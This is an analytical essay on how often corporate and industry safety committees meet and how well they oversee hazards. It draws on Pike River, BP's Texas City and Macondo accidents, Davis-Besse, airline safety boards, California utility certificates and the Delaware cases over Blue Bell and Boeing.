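Two more committee meetings would probably not have changed much if they had followed the usual pattern. The committee got its information from the health and safety manager, who had not seen Stewart's reports, and Dow did not think the committee would normally receive the Hawcroft review. In the simple model of meeting times, extra meetings add very little when every report omits the same warning, which is the case here.

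Holding the missed meetings might still have helped. The health and safety manager presented to the committee in person when it visited the mine, and two directors with only safety to discuss might have asked about gas when a full board worried about production did not. They would also have needed to doubt the answers. If the board heard on 15 November that methane was a nuisance, its members had no figures to challenge that.

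The committee could have obtained such figures through outside audits of the mine's safety systems. It had recommended these audits, but senior managers wanted to wait until the systems were established, and the committee didn't insist. One audit, delivered to the directors by the auditor, would probably have been more useful than a year of monthly injury rates. It might not have saved the mine, because the directors would still have had to stop or slow production at a company that badly needed to sell coal.

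### What BP's committee heard before Texas City

The safety committee of BP's board received warnings about process safety for years. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at the company's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. At the urging of the US Chemical Safety Board, BP commissioned an outside review by the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former secretary of state James Baker. The panel examined how BP managed safety at its five American refineries and left the causes of the explosion to other investigators.

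BP's management sent a yearly report on health, safety and the environment to the board's Environment and Ethics Assurance Committee. The Baker Panel read the reports for 1999 to 2005. The table summarises four of them.

| Year covered | Warnings in the report | Management's response |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Three serious incidents at the Grangemouth complex in Scotland; process safety listed among the key risks | A company-wide process safety standard |
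| 2001 | A major shutdown at Texas City linked to the condition of the plant; equipment failure still a high risk | New standards for process safety and major accidents |
| 2002 | Safety standards not fully adopted; no division had finished all the actions from its own investigations | A promise to monitor overdue inspections and leaks |
| 2003 | Inconsistent use of the process safety standard; cases of non-compliance with internal rules | A stronger standard, and more people and money |

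The report for 2004 described no real improvement in the widespread tolerance of rule-breaking. That report may have come too late to matter, since the report for 2003 discussed accidents from early 2004.

BP's committee therefore knew much more than the directors of Pike River, and its papers covered the right kind of risk. But the warnings recurred, and each time management responded with another standard or programme. The committee needed evidence that the previous one had worked. The promised figures on leaks and overdue inspections would have provided some, but the later reports did not include them. The report for 2003 instead gave injury rates and showed that major incidents related to plant integrity had fallen from 63 to 37. The Baker Panel objected that process accidents are too infrequent for a year-to-year change to mean much. Between 2002 and 2004, leaks increased at BP's refinery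 in Toledo, as did overdue inspections at Whiting, near Chicago.

A director who remembered the promise could have asked for the figures. Perhaps someone did, but the Panel never spoke to the board and received only parts of some of the committee's minutes. It had much less access to the directors than the Pike River inquiry, at which Dow testified at length. The Panel also acknowledged that it was reading the reports with hindsight.

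Even a persistent director would have struggled to find out about a particular refinery. By the time the Panel reported, each refinery manager wrote a yearly report, the refining business combined these into one, a larger division combined that with others, and head office summarised the result for the committee. This process removed the figures for individual refineries. Meeting more often would not have given the committee those figures, but asking for them might have.

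Some incidents probably went unreported. BP counted "high potential" incidents, which could easily have become major ones. These should outnumber major incidents, because most dangerous events don't end in disaster. From 2000 to 2005, however, Texas City reported 5 high potential incidents and 14 major ones, and Whiting reported 9 and 18. In the Baker Panel's survey, 47% of operators and 56% of maintenance technicians at Texas City agreed that workers generally didn't bother to report minor process incidents. BP's own investigators had found that employees there regarded small fires as a fact of life.

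### What the Baker Panel concluded about the board

The Panel asked how a board could oversee process safety when the company had no effective system for managing it. It concluded that management was responsible for creating one and that the board had not ensured that management did so. It presented this as a failure to follow best practice and said it did not believe the directors had broken any legal duty.

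It found that executives either did not receive information about problems at particular refineries or did not respond to it effectively, but it did not establish which. Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the Chemical Safety Board, made a similar criticism of BP's board, according to Claims Journal (2007). If the information never reached the board, the company needs better reports, but directors who received it and did nothing may need more expertise or more willingness to challenge executives.

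The Baker Panel recommended that BP develop leading and lagging indicators of process safety for its managers and board. It also recommended that the board hire an independent monitor for at least five years to report to it annually on whether BP was carrying out the panel's recommendations. Annual reports are infrequent, but these would come from someone outside management.

The Panel partly recognised a weakness in its evidence when it noted that BP was not alone in using injury rates to judge process safety. If most refiners did this, the practice can't by itself explain why the explosion happened at BP. It may still have been dangerous everywhere, just as driving without a seat belt is dangerous even for the many people who never crash.

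### From Texas City to the Deepwater Horizon

Claims Journal reported that by March 2007 BP had created a board to oversee its American operations and a system to keep its main board better informed about refinery safety. On 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosion and fire on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig BP had hired from Transocean, killed 11 people.

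In *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), the U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that both companies' boards had emphasised personal safety and commercial risk without making sure that anyone was preventing major accidents. The agency acknowledged that BP's board had improved since Texas City but thought serious problems remained. It noted that BP had suffered four major process safety accidents in ten years, in different parts of its business, and asked whether BP's board was engaged enough.

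These conclusions rest on less direct evidence than the findings about Pike River. The chapter on governance relied mainly on public records, including what the two companies told their shareholders. Annual reports contain what a board wanted investors to read and leave out what directors asked in committee meetings. Four accidents in ten years is a bad record, but judging how bad requires comparing it with the records of other companies of similar size and risk.

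Other investigations also paid little attention to the company's leadership. The Belfer Center's *How BP commission dropped ball* argued that a broader assessment would have shown how governance failures at the highest levels can lead to catastrophe, and called BP's own accident report narrow. The disaster therefore provides better evidence about what happened to safety policies as they were passed down to the rig than about what warnings reached the directors.

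The U.S. Chemical Safety Board traced one such policy at BP. In May 2008, partly in response to the Baker Panel, BP presented a plan to its drilling leaders in the Gulf of Mexico. The leaders were to work with contractors to list the barriers that prevent a major accident, such as a blowout, and agree who was responsible for each. The investigators found little evidence that BP pursued the plan with its contractors, and no document showing that BP or Transocean had divided up responsibility for the barriers at Macondo.

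The agreement meant to connect the two companies' safety systems was five pages long. Its main table listed six subjects, five of them about personal safety, such as fall protection and travel. The agreement also called for a joint steering team of managers to meet every quarter and resolve gaps in safety, but it set no date for creating the team. A separate contract contained process safety conditions, which were to take effect in September 2010, five months after the blowout.

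If BP's board had asked whether the company had responded to the Baker Panel, managers could truthfully have said yes, because they had studied its findings and written a plan. To discover that the plan had stalled, someone would have had to ask for the list of barriers at a particular well. The independent monitor that the Panel recommended might not have asked for it, because the Panel's work covered refineries and Macondo was part of the drilling business.

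Pay may have affected what managers worked on. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, BP employees' individual performance plans lacked process safety measures. Bob Dudley, who became chief executive after the disaster, began reviewing pay throughout the company so that it would reward safety. When the agency criticised BP in 2012, the company responded that it had taken concrete steps to improve safety and risk management worldwide (Los Angeles Times, *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill*, 2012).

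### What guidance asks of directors

The Baker Panel used British guidance to describe what a good board does. In 2001 Britain's Health and Safety Commission advised boards to stay informed about safety risks and to appoint one of their members as health and safety director. A 2006 report for the British regulator set out seven principles for overseeing workplace safety, which the Panel adapted to process safety. Under the adapted principles, every director should understand the company's main process safety issues, and at least one should be responsible for challenging how the company oversees them. Executives' incentives should take account of both leading and lagging indicators. The board can assign responsibility for safety to its existing committees or create a new one. None of the principles specifies a number of meetings.

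The OECD's 2012 guidance for hazardous industries calls on senior leaders to be active and visible in process safety. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board notes that some guidance doesn't make clear whether "senior leadership" includes outside directors. This matters because an outside director may see a plant only once a year, while a chief executive can visit every week. The agency says directors should know the major accident risks and insist on the information they need to oversee them, without micromanaging. It adds that some directors need enough training and experience to judge whether that information is adequate. The agency has since written separate advice for offshore companies, *Best Practice Guidance for Corporate Boards of Directors and Executives*.

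Much of the support for this advice comes from accidents at companies that didn't follow it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also gives a positive example, the British utility Scottish Power, which reviewed process safety indicators in monthly meetings at every level from the individual plant to the board. Judith Hackitt, who chaired the British regulator, praised Scottish Power's board for leading the way, and the Chemical Safety Board credits the approach with benefiting both safety and profits.

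Pike River's board also received safety figures every month, so the two companies differed more in what they measured than in how often directors looked at the figures. But Scottish Power is one company, and the agency's account draws on a speech and a presentation about the company's own system. Neither source can show how many accidents the company would have had without that system.

A proper test could track leaks at companies whose boards start to receive process safety indicators and at similar companies whose boards don't. Differences in reporting would make this difficult. In a typical year BP's Cherry Point refinery reported about 295 near misses and its Carson refinery about 36, and the Baker Panel suspected that much of the variation between BP's refineries came from how well they detected and reported such events. As with workplace injuries, a board's interest could also increase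 the number of reports, so researchers would do best to count only leaks large enough to set off automatic detectors.

### Hazards caught in time

A fair test of safety committees would include the accidents they prevented, but there is little public record of these. If a committee asks about a seized relief valve and management replaces it, the records are a work order and a line in confidential minutes. The company has little reason to announce that one of its plants had been dangerous. Nobody can be sure that the valve would have caused an accident, so even the directors may not know whether they prevented one.

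A discovery at the Whiting refinery shows how such a case can become public, although outside engineers made it rather than a board committee. In March 2006, consultants for the Baker Panel inspected the pressure relief system on one of the refinery's towers. Beneath each relief valve was a rupture disk, a thin seal that bursts when the pressure in the tower gets too high. A disk responds to the difference in pressure between its two sides, so pressure trapped above it can stop it from bursting when it should. The consultants found trapped pressure at several valves, which could have made the whole relief system ineffective.

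In their quarterly logs for the previous two years, operators had recorded higher pressure than intended at seven of the eight valves. BP's investigation found that the problem had existed for seven years. Staff had not followed the procedure for ordering repairs, and managers had repeatedly put off modifying the system because they thought it was safe enough. BP corrected the fault promptly once the consultants pointed it out.

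BP said that the relief valves had always worked when required, so it is unclear whether the inspection prevented an explosion. The consultants then investigated why the fault had lasted so long, and identified poor training and the lack of a system for refinery managers to review such problems. A board committee could have commissioned the same inspection years earlier. The fault at Whiting became public only because 15 people had died at another refinery and an outside panel then published its findings.

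## Safety committees required at nuclear plants, airlines and Californian utilities

Rules or official guidance call for a safety committee at nuclear plants, airlines and Californian electricity companies. A regulator's rule covers a whole industry, while inquiries examine only the few companies where something went badly wrong. The rules and guidance show that people with long experience of a hazard thought a safety committee was worth asking for. They are weaker evidence that the committees work, because regulators can be wrong and a company can comply only on paper.

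The nuclear and airline committees are also made up of managers and specialists, not directors. Studying them can show what regular safety reviews achieve, but little about boards.

| Committee | Who sits on it | Whom it answers to | Minimum meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offsite review committee at an American nuclear plant | Specialists, few of whom run the plant | A senior executive | Quarterly in the first year, then every six months |
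| Airline safety review board | The top executive, senior managers and the safety manager as adviser | The top executive | The airline decides |
| Airline safety action group | Managers and front-line staff | Senior management | The airline decides |
| Board safety committee at a Californian utility | Directors with relevant safety experience | The full board | None |

### Offsite review at nuclear plants

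American nuclear plants have long had a review committee of people who mostly don't work at the plant. The idea dates from around 1970, when a group with experience mainly in running reactors drafted a standard for administering nuclear plants. According to the American Nuclear Society (ANS), federal regulators endorsed the draft, which became a national standard in 1972.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also published standard technical specifications, a template for the operating rules in each plant's licence. The older versions required the offsite committee to meet at least quarterly in the first year of operation and at least every six months after that. People directly responsible for running the plant could make up only a minority of the quorum. The committee advised a senior executive, so it was not a board committee, although companies often called it a "review board".

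An offsite safety committee that meets twice a year is better suited to problems that build up over years, such as corrosion, than to faults that give only a few months' warning. In the simple model of meeting times, where a fault gives 90 days' warning, a committee on that schedule meets in time in only 44% of cases. The committee is a secondary check, since operators watch the reactor all day and the NRC keeps its own inspectors at the site.

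### The hole in the reactor head

On 5 March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a football in the head of the reactor vessel, the steel lid that helps keep cooling water in. Boric acid in the water had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining was left, and it held the pressure though it was not designed to. The investigative office of the US Congress called this the American nuclear industry's most serious safety issue since the 1979 Three Mile Island accident (GAO, 2004).

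The warning signs described in the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* included more than 30 years of reported corrosion from similar leaks and more than 15 years of leaks from this type of nozzle. In tests, acid from a leaking nozzle could corrode about four inches of steel a year, enough to get through the head in about 20 months. A committee that met every six months would have had about three meetings in that time.

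The NRC task force concluded that the damage was preventable. It blamed the plant for not giving safety problems enough attention, and the industry for not following up on lessons from other plants. It also blamed the NRC, where some staff knew about the corrosion tests but many did not.

The regulator, the NRC, had also let the plant run for longer than it first wanted. In 2001 it recommended that the most susceptible plants inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, the owner of Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor in the spring. The NRC began drafting an order to shut the plant down, but then accepted a compromise date of 16 February 2002. The hole was probably already there during this delay.

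### What the review groups missed

In August 2002 NRC officials asked FirstEnergy's executives why independent reviewers had not caught the problem. The transcript (NRC, 2002) covers three groups, each of which had failed in a different way.

Lew Myers, the chief operating officer, said that the company's offsite committee, called the nuclear review board, met routinely. But the company didn't usually bring members to the plant to watch programmes such as the boric acid inspections, because staff were too busy during refuelling, when the reactor is shut down and workers can get to its head. Myers was considering bringing some members in at those times, and had asked an outsider, Darrell Eisenhut, to assess the board.

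One visit during refuelling, with a look at the reactor head, would probably have been worth more than several extra meetings elsewhere.

In 1999 the quality assurance staff, who audited the plant's work, gave managers a useful warning that the plant was bad at finding the causes of its problems, that faults kept recurring and that nobody was tracking the trend. Myers admitted that the senior team "didn't do much with that". But in 2000 the same department reported that workers had cleaned the reactor head thoroughly. Myers thought the auditor had obviously never gone down to look.

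The third, an independent safety engineering group, no longer existed by 2002. It had once reviewed a proposal to postpone a modification to the structure on top of the reactor head. Its members seemed uneasy and asked whether the work could be done one or two refuellings sooner, but they eventually agreed to the delay. Jack Grobe, the NRC official in the chair, suggested that even this group had put production first, and a FirstEnergy investigator agreed that it had in that one case.

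These accounts come from FirstEnergy, which needed the NRC's permission to restart its reactor. Myers held a post the company had created in response to the damage, so he had a reason to describe the old arrangements as weak and the new ones as strong. But he was also admitting his company's failures, which makes the basic facts easier to believe.

### Monthly at one plant, weekly at another

At the same meeting, Steve Loehlein, who led FirstEnergy's investigation, gave a rare comparison of how often two similar committees met. Each of the company's plants had a corrective action review board, a management committee that checked how staff classified and fixed reported problems. Loehlein had sat on the committee at Beaver Valley, in Pennsylvania, which met every week and went through many reports, including minor ones. He thought the committee at Davis-Besse had met about once a month and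 looked mainly at the most serious reports. Both plants followed the same company procedure, which Loehlein said had probably allowed too much flexibility.

Weekly meetings alone might not have saved the reactor head. The two committees also read different things, and this was probably more important than how often they met. According to FirstEnergy, staff at Davis-Besse had adequately recorded the plant's faults, but had underestimated what they meant and put them in the wrong categories. If a sign of corrosion was labelled minor, a committee that read only the serious reports would not have seen it, however often it met.

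How often a committee meets still matters because it limits how much the committee can read. If each meeting has time for 20 reports, a monthly committee reads 240 a year and a weekly one reads 1,040. Davis-Besse would have struggled to add the minor reports to its monthly agenda without longer or more frequent meetings. This applies far more to plant managers than to directors, since no board committee should be reading a thousand fault reports.

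The comparison also does not show that Beaver Valley was safer because of its weekly meetings. Davis-Besse's reactor was a make especially prone to cracked nozzles, and Loehlein had served on the committee he praised.

FirstEnergy's investigators gave a broader explanation in their slides on the causes, *Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station*. They blamed both a focus on production, which management had established, and a habit of doing the minimum to satisfy regulators. Committees in such a company can meet on schedule and still approve the cheaper option, as the safety engineering group did.

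### Everything changed at once

Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years. FirstEnergy brought in a new senior team and set up a panel of mostly industry experts to judge whether the plant was ready to restart. FirstEnergy also planned to have its corrective action committee review minor reports as well as serious ones. By December 2002 it had spent more than $400 million on repairs and replacement electricity, according to Ideastream (2002). In June 2004, three months after the NRC allowed the restart, the company named new managers across all three of its nuclear sites (NRC, *Morning Report for June 25, 2004*, 2004).

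The NRC's order *EA-03-214* (2004) also required the company to pay for independent assessments every year for five years, including one of its safety culture. The NRC reviewed 20 of these assessments and was satisfied by 2009, according to its *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*.

If the plant did become safer, nobody can say how much its committees contributed, because new managers, the money or the fear of another shutdown could account for all of the improvement. As a remedy, the NRC wanted outsiders to examine the plant every year and report what they found, much as the Baker Panel recommended for BP.

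### Safety review boards at airlines

Airlines follow standards from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018) tells airlines and other aviation companies to set up safety committees, and describes two levels.

The upper group, the safety review board, includes senior managers and the accountable executive, who is typically the chief executive. The safety manager only advises it. The board sets strategy, allocates money and people, and checks whether the airline is carrying out its safety measures on time. Below it, safety action groups of managers and front-line staff handle practical matters in their own part of the airline, such as the effect of a new procedure or whether a particular safeguard works.

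ICAO does not set a number of meetings for either level, so each airline decides. This is reasonable because the same manual has to suit both a global carrier and a company with a handful of aircraft. The manual recommends that the accountable executive lead regular safety meetings to make decisions promptly and hold managers to their deadlines.

The safety review board has a major advantage over most board committees because its leading member controls the budget and can stop the airline's flights. If the safety manager reports a dangerous fault in a type of aircraft, that member can ground it the same day. A committee of directors would usually have to persuade the person with that authority to do it.

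The disadvantage is that the accountable executive also answers for the airline's costs and timetable, and the safety manager works for him. The manual's description of the line of responsibility ends with the accountable executive and does not mention a board of directors. The chief risk officer of a large American bank reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. An airline's directors can give the safety manager a similar route to the board, but an airline could follow ICAO's advice on committees without doing so.

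The directors could also ask for the committee's minutes, which ICAO lists among the records an airline should keep as evidence that its safety system is operating. The minutes would show which problems the executives had discussed and which they had postponed, in more detail than a board summary.

ICAO relies on escalation as well as scheduled meetings. A manager may accept a risk only up to a set level, and must refer any higher risk to someone with more authority. Escalation fails if the manager misjudges a serious risk as moderate, as staff at Davis-Besse did with the signs of corrosion.

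ICAO partly addresses this with confidential reporting, which lets staff raise a hazard without going through their own manager. The manual says everyone who files a report should hear what the airline decided to do about it. A pilot who gets no reply has little reason to file another report.

### California's certificate

California is the clearest case of a government using money to get company boards to discuss safety. Its large electricity companies had faced enormous claims over wildfires that their equipment started. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies much of northern and central California, filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, two months after one of its power lines started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1054* (2019) became law that July.

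The law offers each utility a yearly certificate. To get one, the company must show that it has a board safety committee whose members have relevant safety experience, and that its board reports to the state on safety. It must also have an approved plan for preventing wildfires, agree to act on the latest assessment of its safety culture, and tie executives' pay to safety.

When a utility with a certificate asks to recover the costs of a wildfire it caused, regulators presume it acted reasonably unless someone shows otherwise, according to the *Certificate (Formerly Safety Certification) FAQ* from Energy Safety, the state office that issues the certificate. If the utility acted unreasonably, the certificate may also limit what it has to repay to the state's wildfire fund. Utilities therefore have a strong financial reason to set up a safety committee, but much less reason to make sure it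 is a good one.

Energy Safety says the certificate confirms that a company has documented the required steps, not that it has done everything possible to prevent fires. The state has dropped the word "safety" from the certificate's name. The law provides no way to revoke a certificate during the 12 months it is valid.

The California Legislature's *Public Utilities Code section 8389* requires a utility to tell the state every quarter what its board safety committee recommended at that quarter's meetings, and what happened to the recommendations in its previous filing. The documents are public, and Energy Safety must carry out an audit if it has reason to doubt what the utility reports.

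The statute sets no minimum number of meetings, but a committee that stopped meeting would soon have nothing to put in its quarterly filing. At Pike River, the company told investors about a safety committee that had not met for almost a year, and a Californian utility would find such a lapse harder to hide. The filing also makes the company follow up on the committee's requests.

The rule has limits. The company describes its own progress, so a repair can appear finished in the filing when it is only half done. Directors may also keep their recommendations vague because they know the public will read them. "Continue to improve vegetation management" is easier to report as implemented than "clear the trees along these twelve lines by June". A committee might make its more pointed requests by phone and leave them out of the formal record.

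### Pacific Gas and Electric

PG&E received its first safety certificate in August 2019, weeks after the law took effect, which left almost no time for a new requirement to change how the company worked. Its chief executive requested another in July 2020, and the company received it in January 2021. Utility Dive's *CPUC safety certification eases PG&E access to wildfire insurance fund* (2021) reports that the state found PG&E had met the "minimum requirements", including having a board safety committee.

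In September 2020, after PG&E had requested the certificate but before it was issued, a tree hit one of the company's power lines and started the Zogg Fire, which killed four people. In July 2021 another tree on a PG&E line started the Dixie Fire, which burned nearly a million acres. Cal Fire, the state's fire agency, traced both fires to the company's equipment. PG&E had a board safety committee throughout. It received another certificate in January 2024, and Energy Safety (2024) again noted that a certificate did not guarantee against wildfires.

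The committee may have prevented other fires, so the ones that happened don't prove it was useless. The number of fires also depends heavily on wind and drought, so a few bad years would be weak evidence about the board even if nothing else had changed.

Much else had also changed at PG&E, which was already under orders to improve before the 2019 law. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Safety Culture and Governance*, consultants from NorthStar assessed the company's safety culture in 2017, and the commission ordered PG&E to carry out their recommendations in 2018. The 2019 law then added the wildfire plans and the rules on pay.

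The California Legislature's *Public Utilities Code* summarises a further decision the commission issued in 2020. The decision dealt with an executive-level chief risk officer and chief safety officer, an independent safety adviser and executives in charge of each region. It also called for the "continuation" of the safety and nuclear oversight committees, which already existed. Comparing PG&E before and after the law therefore mostly means comparing a company that had a board safety committee with the same company after it had kept that committee and added many other reforms.

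Comparing it with other companies is not much easier. The law made the same offer to the other large Californian utilities at the same time, so none of them can be used to estimate what would have happened without it. Utilities in other western states could serve as a comparison, but their forests, weather and liability laws differ.

The quarterly filings would support a more modest study. Researchers could record how specific each recommendation from a utility's safety committee was and how long management took to act on it. Energy Safety's field inspections would independently verify some of the work. If specific recommendations led to repairs that inspectors could find, and the repairs happened sooner where committees met more often, that would be better evidence on meeting frequency than any count of fires.

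## Court cases over boards that did not monitor safety

Few American companies face a rule like California's, but shareholders of a company incorporated in Delaware can sue its directors for making no effort to monitor safety. Shareholders often obtain board minutes before they sue, so these cases give outsiders a rare look at how much time directors spent on safety. Two especially useful cases involve Blue Bell Creameries, which sold contaminated ice cream that killed three people, and Boeing, which had no board safety committee when two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed. Boeing created one in 2019 and had another serious accident in 2024.

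### What the law asks of directors

Directors' duty to monitor comes from *Caremark*, a 1996 decision of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears disputes about companies. The state's Supreme Court confirmed it in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a reporting system that keeps the board informed, and must heed its warnings. They can breach the duty by setting up no system or by consciously ignoring the one they have. To prove that directors ignored a system, shareholders usually point to "red flags", clear warnings that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious harm.

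These cases are very hard for shareholders to win. Morgan Zurn, the judge in both Boeing cases, repeated an old description of the claim as possibly the most difficult in company law (*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, Zurn, 2021). Directors are liable only if they knew they were failing in their duty, not if they were merely inattentive or poorly informed. Delaware's test might well have protected Pike River's directors, who were comfortable with the monthly injury rates they received.

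Another obstacle is that the board normally decides whether the company sues, because the claim belongs to the company, which suffered the loss. Shareholders can go ahead without the board if they show that most directors couldn't judge the matter fairly, for example because they would probably be liable themselves. Shareholders must show this with specific facts at the start of the case. According to Today's General Counsel's *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit* (2025), Zurn ruled that at this stage shareholders must rely on what they obtain under Section 220 of the Delaware Code, which lets them request a company's books and records.

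The company has a strong reason to hand over any page that shows directors discussing safety, because a court may infer that information helpful to the directors does not exist if it is missing from the documents (first Boeing ruling, quoted by the law firm Weil Gotshal, 2021). If the documents contain almost nothing about safety, the board probably didn't discuss it much.

This evidence has the same bias as accident inquiries, because shareholders sue after disasters. It is also one-sided, because a judge deciding whether a case can continue assumes that the shareholders' specific allegations are true. The rulings on Blue Bell and the 737 MAX only allowed the cases to continue. There had been no trial in either case, and neither court found that the directors had broken their duty.

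### Blue Bell's board

Blue Bell's ice cream contained listeria, a dangerous bacterium. Jack Marchand, a shareholder, alleged that the board had no committee for food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no process requiring managers to report on it. The board's minutes showed no regular discussion of food safety. Managers had given directors some favourable information, but not important reports that were much less favourable. According to VanHofwegen's *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a summary for law students, managers received ten listeria reports in the year before the outbreak, and the minutes for that year mentioned none of them.

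The Court of Chancery dismissed the case. According to a summary on JD Supra, a legal news site, the court thought the allegations cast doubt on how well the board's reporting system worked, but not on whether the board had one. The state's Supreme Court unanimously reversed the dismissal in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019).

The Supreme Court's reasoning depended on how much food safety mattered to Blue Bell. Foley & Lardner's *Expansive Interpretation of Caremark Creates Challenges for Private Company Boards* notes that the company made only ice cream and could thrive only if customers were confident that it was safe. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes the court's central point that if a board makes no effort to stay informed about a compliance issue this important, a court can infer that it did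 not act in good faith. Blue Bell had nominally complied with federal food safety rules, but the court did not accept this as evidence that the board itself was monitoring anything.

Neither *Marchand* nor either of the Boeing rulings sets a minimum number of board meetings. In *Marchand*, the Supreme Court's list of the board's failings included the lack of a schedule for considering food safety regularly, "such as quarterly or biannually", but it gave those frequencies only as examples. In 2021 Zurn wrote that the list was not prescriptive and that directors have great discretion to design a system that suits their business.

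A schedule would have given Blue Bell's directors regular chances to ask about contamination. They would still have needed managers to bring them the listeria reports, so the lack of any reporting process was at least as serious as the lack of a schedule.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The shareholders' account of Boeing is much more detailed. From 2011 to August 2019 the board had five standing committees, and none of their charters mentioned aircraft safety. The audit committee handled risk in general but concentrated on finance and production. It never discussed the safety of the 737 MAX from the start of the aircraft's development until regulators grounded it in 2019. When the full board approved the aircraft in August 2011, no director asked how its larger engines would affect safety, according to three people who were there.

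The engines tended to tilt the aircraft's nose up, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push it down. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and a false reading could trigger it repeatedly. Boeing's internal analysis found that the result could be catastrophic if pilots took more than ten seconds to respond, but the pilots' manuals did not properly describe MCAS. Employees also warned about exhausted workers and pressure to build the aircraft quickly. Some complaints reached senior managers, but none reached the directors. Boeing's "safety review board" was a management committee with no link to the board of directors.

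On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive, first wrote to the directors about it a week later. On 12 November the Wall Street Journal reported that nobody had told airline managers or pilots about MCAS. Muilenburg told the board the article was "categorically false". The directors first discussed the crash together on 23 November, in an optional call with no minutes.

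At its regular meeting in December, the board set aside five minutes for eight items, including delays in delivering the MAX, and another five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters. In February 2019 it decided to put off any investigation of its own at least until regulators had finished theirs. On 10 March a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

In the 132 days between the crashes, Boeing's directors had two regular board meetings as well as the optional call, and Muilenburg sent them a business summary every month. The February summary did not mention the Lion Air crash. If the board had met every month and relied on Muilenburg, it would mostly have received more assurances that the aircraft was safe.

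Unlike Pike River's directors, Boeing's directors had learned from the press what management might be leaving out. They could have hired independent engineers, who would have had a good chance of finding the problem. Soon after the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that without a software fix, MCAS would cause a fatal crash every two to three years. Boeing also judged the risk unacceptable.

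Five days after the second crash, director Arthur Collins proposed devoting a whole board meeting to quality. He recalled that at Medtronic, a medical device company, he had begun every board meeting with product safety, before finances. Zurn treated his emails as evidence that the directors knew what they should have been doing. In late April the board spent about two and a quarter hours on the 737 MAX.

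In September 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery let Boeing shareholders pursue claims that the directors had no system to monitor aircraft safety and ignored the Lion Air crash as a warning sign. She dismissed the shareholders' claims against Boeing's officers and their claim over former chief executive Dennis Muilenburg's retirement pay.

The two sides settled that November, and the court approved the agreement in March 2022. *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) summarises the terms. Boeing received $237.5 million, because the claim belonged to the company. It had to have an independent board committee on aerospace safety and at least three directors with expertise in aviation, engineering or product safety. It also had to separate the jobs of chief executive and board chair. A new safety organisation within the company would report to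 both the chief engineer and the committee.

### A safety committee that met often

Boeing's board set up a temporary committee in April 2019 to study how the company designed and built aircraft. Its chairman, the retired admiral Edmund Giambastiani, was the only director at more than half of its 18 fact-finding sessions. The board created the permanent Aerospace Safety Committee that August on the temporary committee's recommendation. The table compares the shareholders' account of the period before the crashes with the board records from 2022 to 2024.

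| | Before the crashes | 2022 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Board committee for aircraft safety | None | Aerospace Safety Committee |
| Aircraft safety at board meetings | Not a regular item | Discussed at every meeting |
| Employees' safety concerns | No route to the board | Regular reports on the "Speak Up" programme |
| First response to an accident | Email from the chief executive after a week | Committee meeting within a day |

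Boeing's permanent committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, or about nine times a year, which is more than twice the minimum for risk committees at large American banks. If the court exhibits are in date order, about 15 of the meetings took place in 2022 and 2023, and eight in the first seven months of 2024, after the next accident. The committee apparently met more often after something had gone wrong, as did the boards that Vafeas studied.

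Boeing's *Aerospace Safety Committee Charter* (2025) has the committee meet alongside regular board meetings and whenever its chair calls a meeting, but it does not set a number of meetings. Executives must report significant safety events at every meeting, and the committee must review the Speak Up process and the FAA's safety directives at least twice a year. The committee can hire outside experts at the company's expense. Boeing also aims to tell directors about significant incidents within 24 hours or as soon as practicable.

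### The door plug

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. The aircraft landed safely, and eight people had minor injuries. Investigators found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. The fuselage had arrived from a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, with faulty rivets, and Boeing workers had removed the bolts to open the plug for the repair. They closed it without putting the bolts back, and did not record the removal or carry out a quality inspection.

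The Aerospace Safety Committee met within a day and twice more over the next week, and arranged for some members to join a factory inspection. It responded far more quickly than the board had after the Lion Air crash, but it hadn't prevented the blowout. An FAA audit that ended in March identified 97 alleged cases of noncompliance. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, linked the blowout to "systemic nonconformance issues".

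Directors could not have checked the bolts themselves, but they had heard about problems with manufacturing records. Workers sometimes "stamped" a step as complete when they should not have. Management's compliance report for 2022 described new training, simpler instructions and a search for the causes. In the 2023 report, management acknowledged that the rate of improper stamping had stayed steady since 2021 and that these efforts had not yet produced meaningful improvement. BP's committee had received similar reports, but Boeing's executives said openly that their efforts had not yet worked, which gave Boeing's directors a reason to demand a different approach.

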